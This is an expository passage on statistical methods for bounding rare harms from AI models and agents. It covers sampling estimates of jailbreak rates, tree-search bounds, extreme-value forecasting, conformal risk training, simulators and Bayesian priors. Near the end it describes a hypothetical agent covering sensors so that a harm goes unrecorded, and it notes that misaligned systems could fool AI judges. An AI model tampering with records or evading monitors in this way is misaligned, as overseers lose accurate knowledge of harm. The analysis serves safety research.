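Angell and colleagues showed how much ordinary testing misses. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

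To estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one request, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations towards harmful answers. They sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose one answer in ten is harmful under the copy, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers with a weight of 0.001 each, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Their method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

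The result is an estimate, not an upper limit. If the original model has a kind of harmful answer that the copy rarely produces, 500 samples will probably contain none of it, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error. An estimate for one request is also a poor guide to similar requests. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% for one request.

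*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on the probability of harm that hold with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. A model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, so its possible answers form a branching tree. The method searches the tree for branches that have already become harmful and adds up their probabilities. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the sum is a valid lower limit on the probability of harm.

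In one test, they asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a term from a short list. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% upper limit of about 5% on the probability of one. The tree search proved that this probability was at least six in ten million. The upper limit is about 80,000 times the lower one.

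A lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. In principle, the same tree also gives an upper limit, which is one minus the total probability of the answers known to be harmless. Long answers have far too many branches for this to help. An exception is an agent that picks from a fixed menu of 40,000 steps without first reasoning in text. If its owners knew which steps were dangerous, they could add up the probabilities of those steps exactly.

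### Forecasting the worst request

The owners also need to know about situations the agent has not met yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test request produces a harmful output, even if none ever appears. They use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of requests.

Their method again comes from extreme value theory. It assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability of harm among the requests shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 requests is then about 1.7%.

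Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of the riskiest request in a large set, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They mostly measured a request's risk as the probability that the model would respond with one specific harmful text. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but some misses were so large that the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50.

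The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. They are still useful to a developer who wants early warning, but a 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

### Average loss in the worst cases

Instead of the average loss over all steps, the owners could control the average over the worst 1% of them. Financial firms call this quantity the conditional value-at-risk. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extend conformal risk control to it. If q is the share of cases in the tail, they replace each loss L by

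t + max(L − t, 0)/q

where t is a number that the user chooses without looking at the calibration data. For any t, the expected value of this new loss is at least the average of L over the worst share q, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. The new loss also rises and falls with the old one, which means that the usual proof still works.

Like conformal risk control, the method needs a largest possible loss, B, and dividing by q makes B matter more. The £10 million accident earlier added £5,000 to the average cost of a step. With t = 0, it adds £500,000 to the average over the worst 1% of steps, even if nothing went wrong in the trial, and the full £10 million to the average over the worst 0.05%. A catastrophe that has never happened affects the calculation only through the value the owners supply for B.

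Yeh and colleagues also prove a version in which some losses rise and others fall as the setting becomes stricter. This would matter in a laboratory where blocking a step can cause an accident. However, it is useful only if the worst possible loss at the most cautious setting is already within the target, and that condition fails when a flask may burst if left alone.

They also train the predictor with the risk limit in place, and report better average performance than when the limit is added afterwards. They applied the method to finding tumours in images and to limiting a battery operator's financial losses, where large losses are common enough to appear in the data.

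### Simulated catastrophes

A simulator can run three million steps in a few days, and its catastrophes do no real damage. If none of the steps ends in a catastrophe, the one-in-a-million limit holds for the simulator. To apply that limit to the laboratory, the owners have to add the difference between the simulator and reality. If simulated and real outcomes can differ by 0.1 percentage points in total variation, the limit for the real laboratory is about 0.1%, and the three million simulated steps have added almost nothing. Measuring the difference to within one in a million would again take millions of real steps.

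How much to trust a simulator depends on whether its rules come from physical laws or from data. Engelke and colleagues cite several studies in which AI weather models predicted record-breaking events less well than physics-based models. A learned world model has the same weakness, because its training data doesn't include the catastrophe.

Simulation is more useful for finding catastrophes than for ruling them out. If the owners simulate 99 explosions, they can calibrate the guardrail on these cases alone, so that it lets through at most 5% of the steps that cause them. If real explosions of that kind get similar harm scores, the guardrail makes them 20 times rarer. It does nothing about kinds of explosion that nobody thought to simulate.

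### What a prior contributes

A Bayesian can combine a log that shows no catastrophes with other knowledge, such as an argument from chemistry that a catastrophe is impossible. Suppose the owners are 90% sure that the reagents on their shelves cannot produce an explosion large enough to breach the shield. Their estimate of the risk then depends heavily on how they spread the remaining 10% over the possible nonzero rates of such explosions.

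If they spread the 10% evenly over every risk from 0 to 1, the 2,000 clean steps reduce it to almost nothing, because most of those risks would have caused an explosion by now. The probability of a catastrophe in the next 50,000 steps is then about 0.005%. If they put the whole 10% on a risk of one in 10,000 per step, the clean steps barely reduce it, because a risk that small would produce 2,000 clean steps 82% of the time. The probability of a catastrophe in the next 50,000 steps is then 8.3%, about 1,500 times as high.

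Both priors assign a 90% probability to the laboratory being safe, and the log is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the owners' beliefs about the small risks that the log cannot test. The bound of Bengio and colleagues uses the most pessimistic plausible theory, so it would keep the one-in-10,000 theory and apply its risk to every step. This is cautious only with respect to the theories that someone has listed.

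I think this is still the most honest assumption available, because the owners have to write it down where a regulator can dispute it.

 At least the dispute is then about chemistry, which chemists can settle by other means than running the laboratory for 400 years.

### Harms that never reach the log

All of these methods assume that the log's labels are correct, but a harm that takes time to appear gets the wrong label. If a vapour from one kind of step causes lung disease after two years, the log of a three-month trial will record every such step as harmless, and the 0.15% limit won't cover the disease.

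If a known share of harms goes unrecorded, the owners can correct for it. For example, if inspectors notice only half of all leaks, a limit of 0.59% on recorded leaks becomes a limit of about 1.2% on all leaks. False alarms also matter when harms are very rare. If one output in a million is harmful, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false reports for each real harm, and someone has to check them all. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges, and they warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that such a judge doesn't detect.

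The worst accidents may destroy their own records. Suppose 100 laboratories each run 2,000 steps, with a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per step, and any catastrophe destroys that laboratory's log. About 18 laboratories will have a catastrophe. A regulator who pools the other 82 logs will count 164,000 clean steps and calculate an upper limit on the risk of about one in 55,000 per step, although the true risk is more than five times as high.

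### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

Bengio and colleagues describe a deeper version of the problem, in which two theories agree about everything in the laboratory except what the "harm" entry in the log means. Under the occurrence theory, the entry is "yes" when harm has occurred, while under the recording theory it is "yes" when the sensors and staff have recorded harm.

As long as recording works, both theories give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the ratio of the weights stays at its prior value even after three million correctly labelled steps.

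The relative weight of the two theories changes only when recording fails. Suppose they start with equal weight, and the agent covers the sensors just before the flask bursts, so the log entry is "no harm". The occurrence theory gave this entry a probability of 10%, because it predicted a burst with 90% probability. The recording theory gave it 99%, because it predicted that the covered sensors would miss the burst. The weight of the occurrence theory falls from 50% to about 9%, and after a second such step to about 1%. The predictor has correctly learned that the entry describes what was recorded, not whether harm occurred, and a guardrail that relies on this prediction will allow steps that hide the damage they cause.

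Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to make the cut-off κ small enough that the plausible set very probably contains both theories for as long as recording has not failed. The guardrail uses the higher of the two theories' harm probabilities, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the record if tampering counts as a harm under the occurrence theory. This requires the occurrence theory to have a reasonable prior weight and to identify tampering in advance.

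A calibrated threshold does not protect against harm missing from the log, because calibration compares harm scores with log entries. Until recording fails, a predictor of actual harm and a predictor of recorded harm look equally accurate. After it fails, the predictor of recorded harm looks more accurate, and recalibrating on the new log would favour it.

The owners can check the record by having people examine a random sample of the steps marked harmless, using instruments that the agent can't reach. If 300 checks find no hidden harm, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of those steps caused any. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million checks with no harm found. Even then, the result would cover only harms that the inspectors can recognise.
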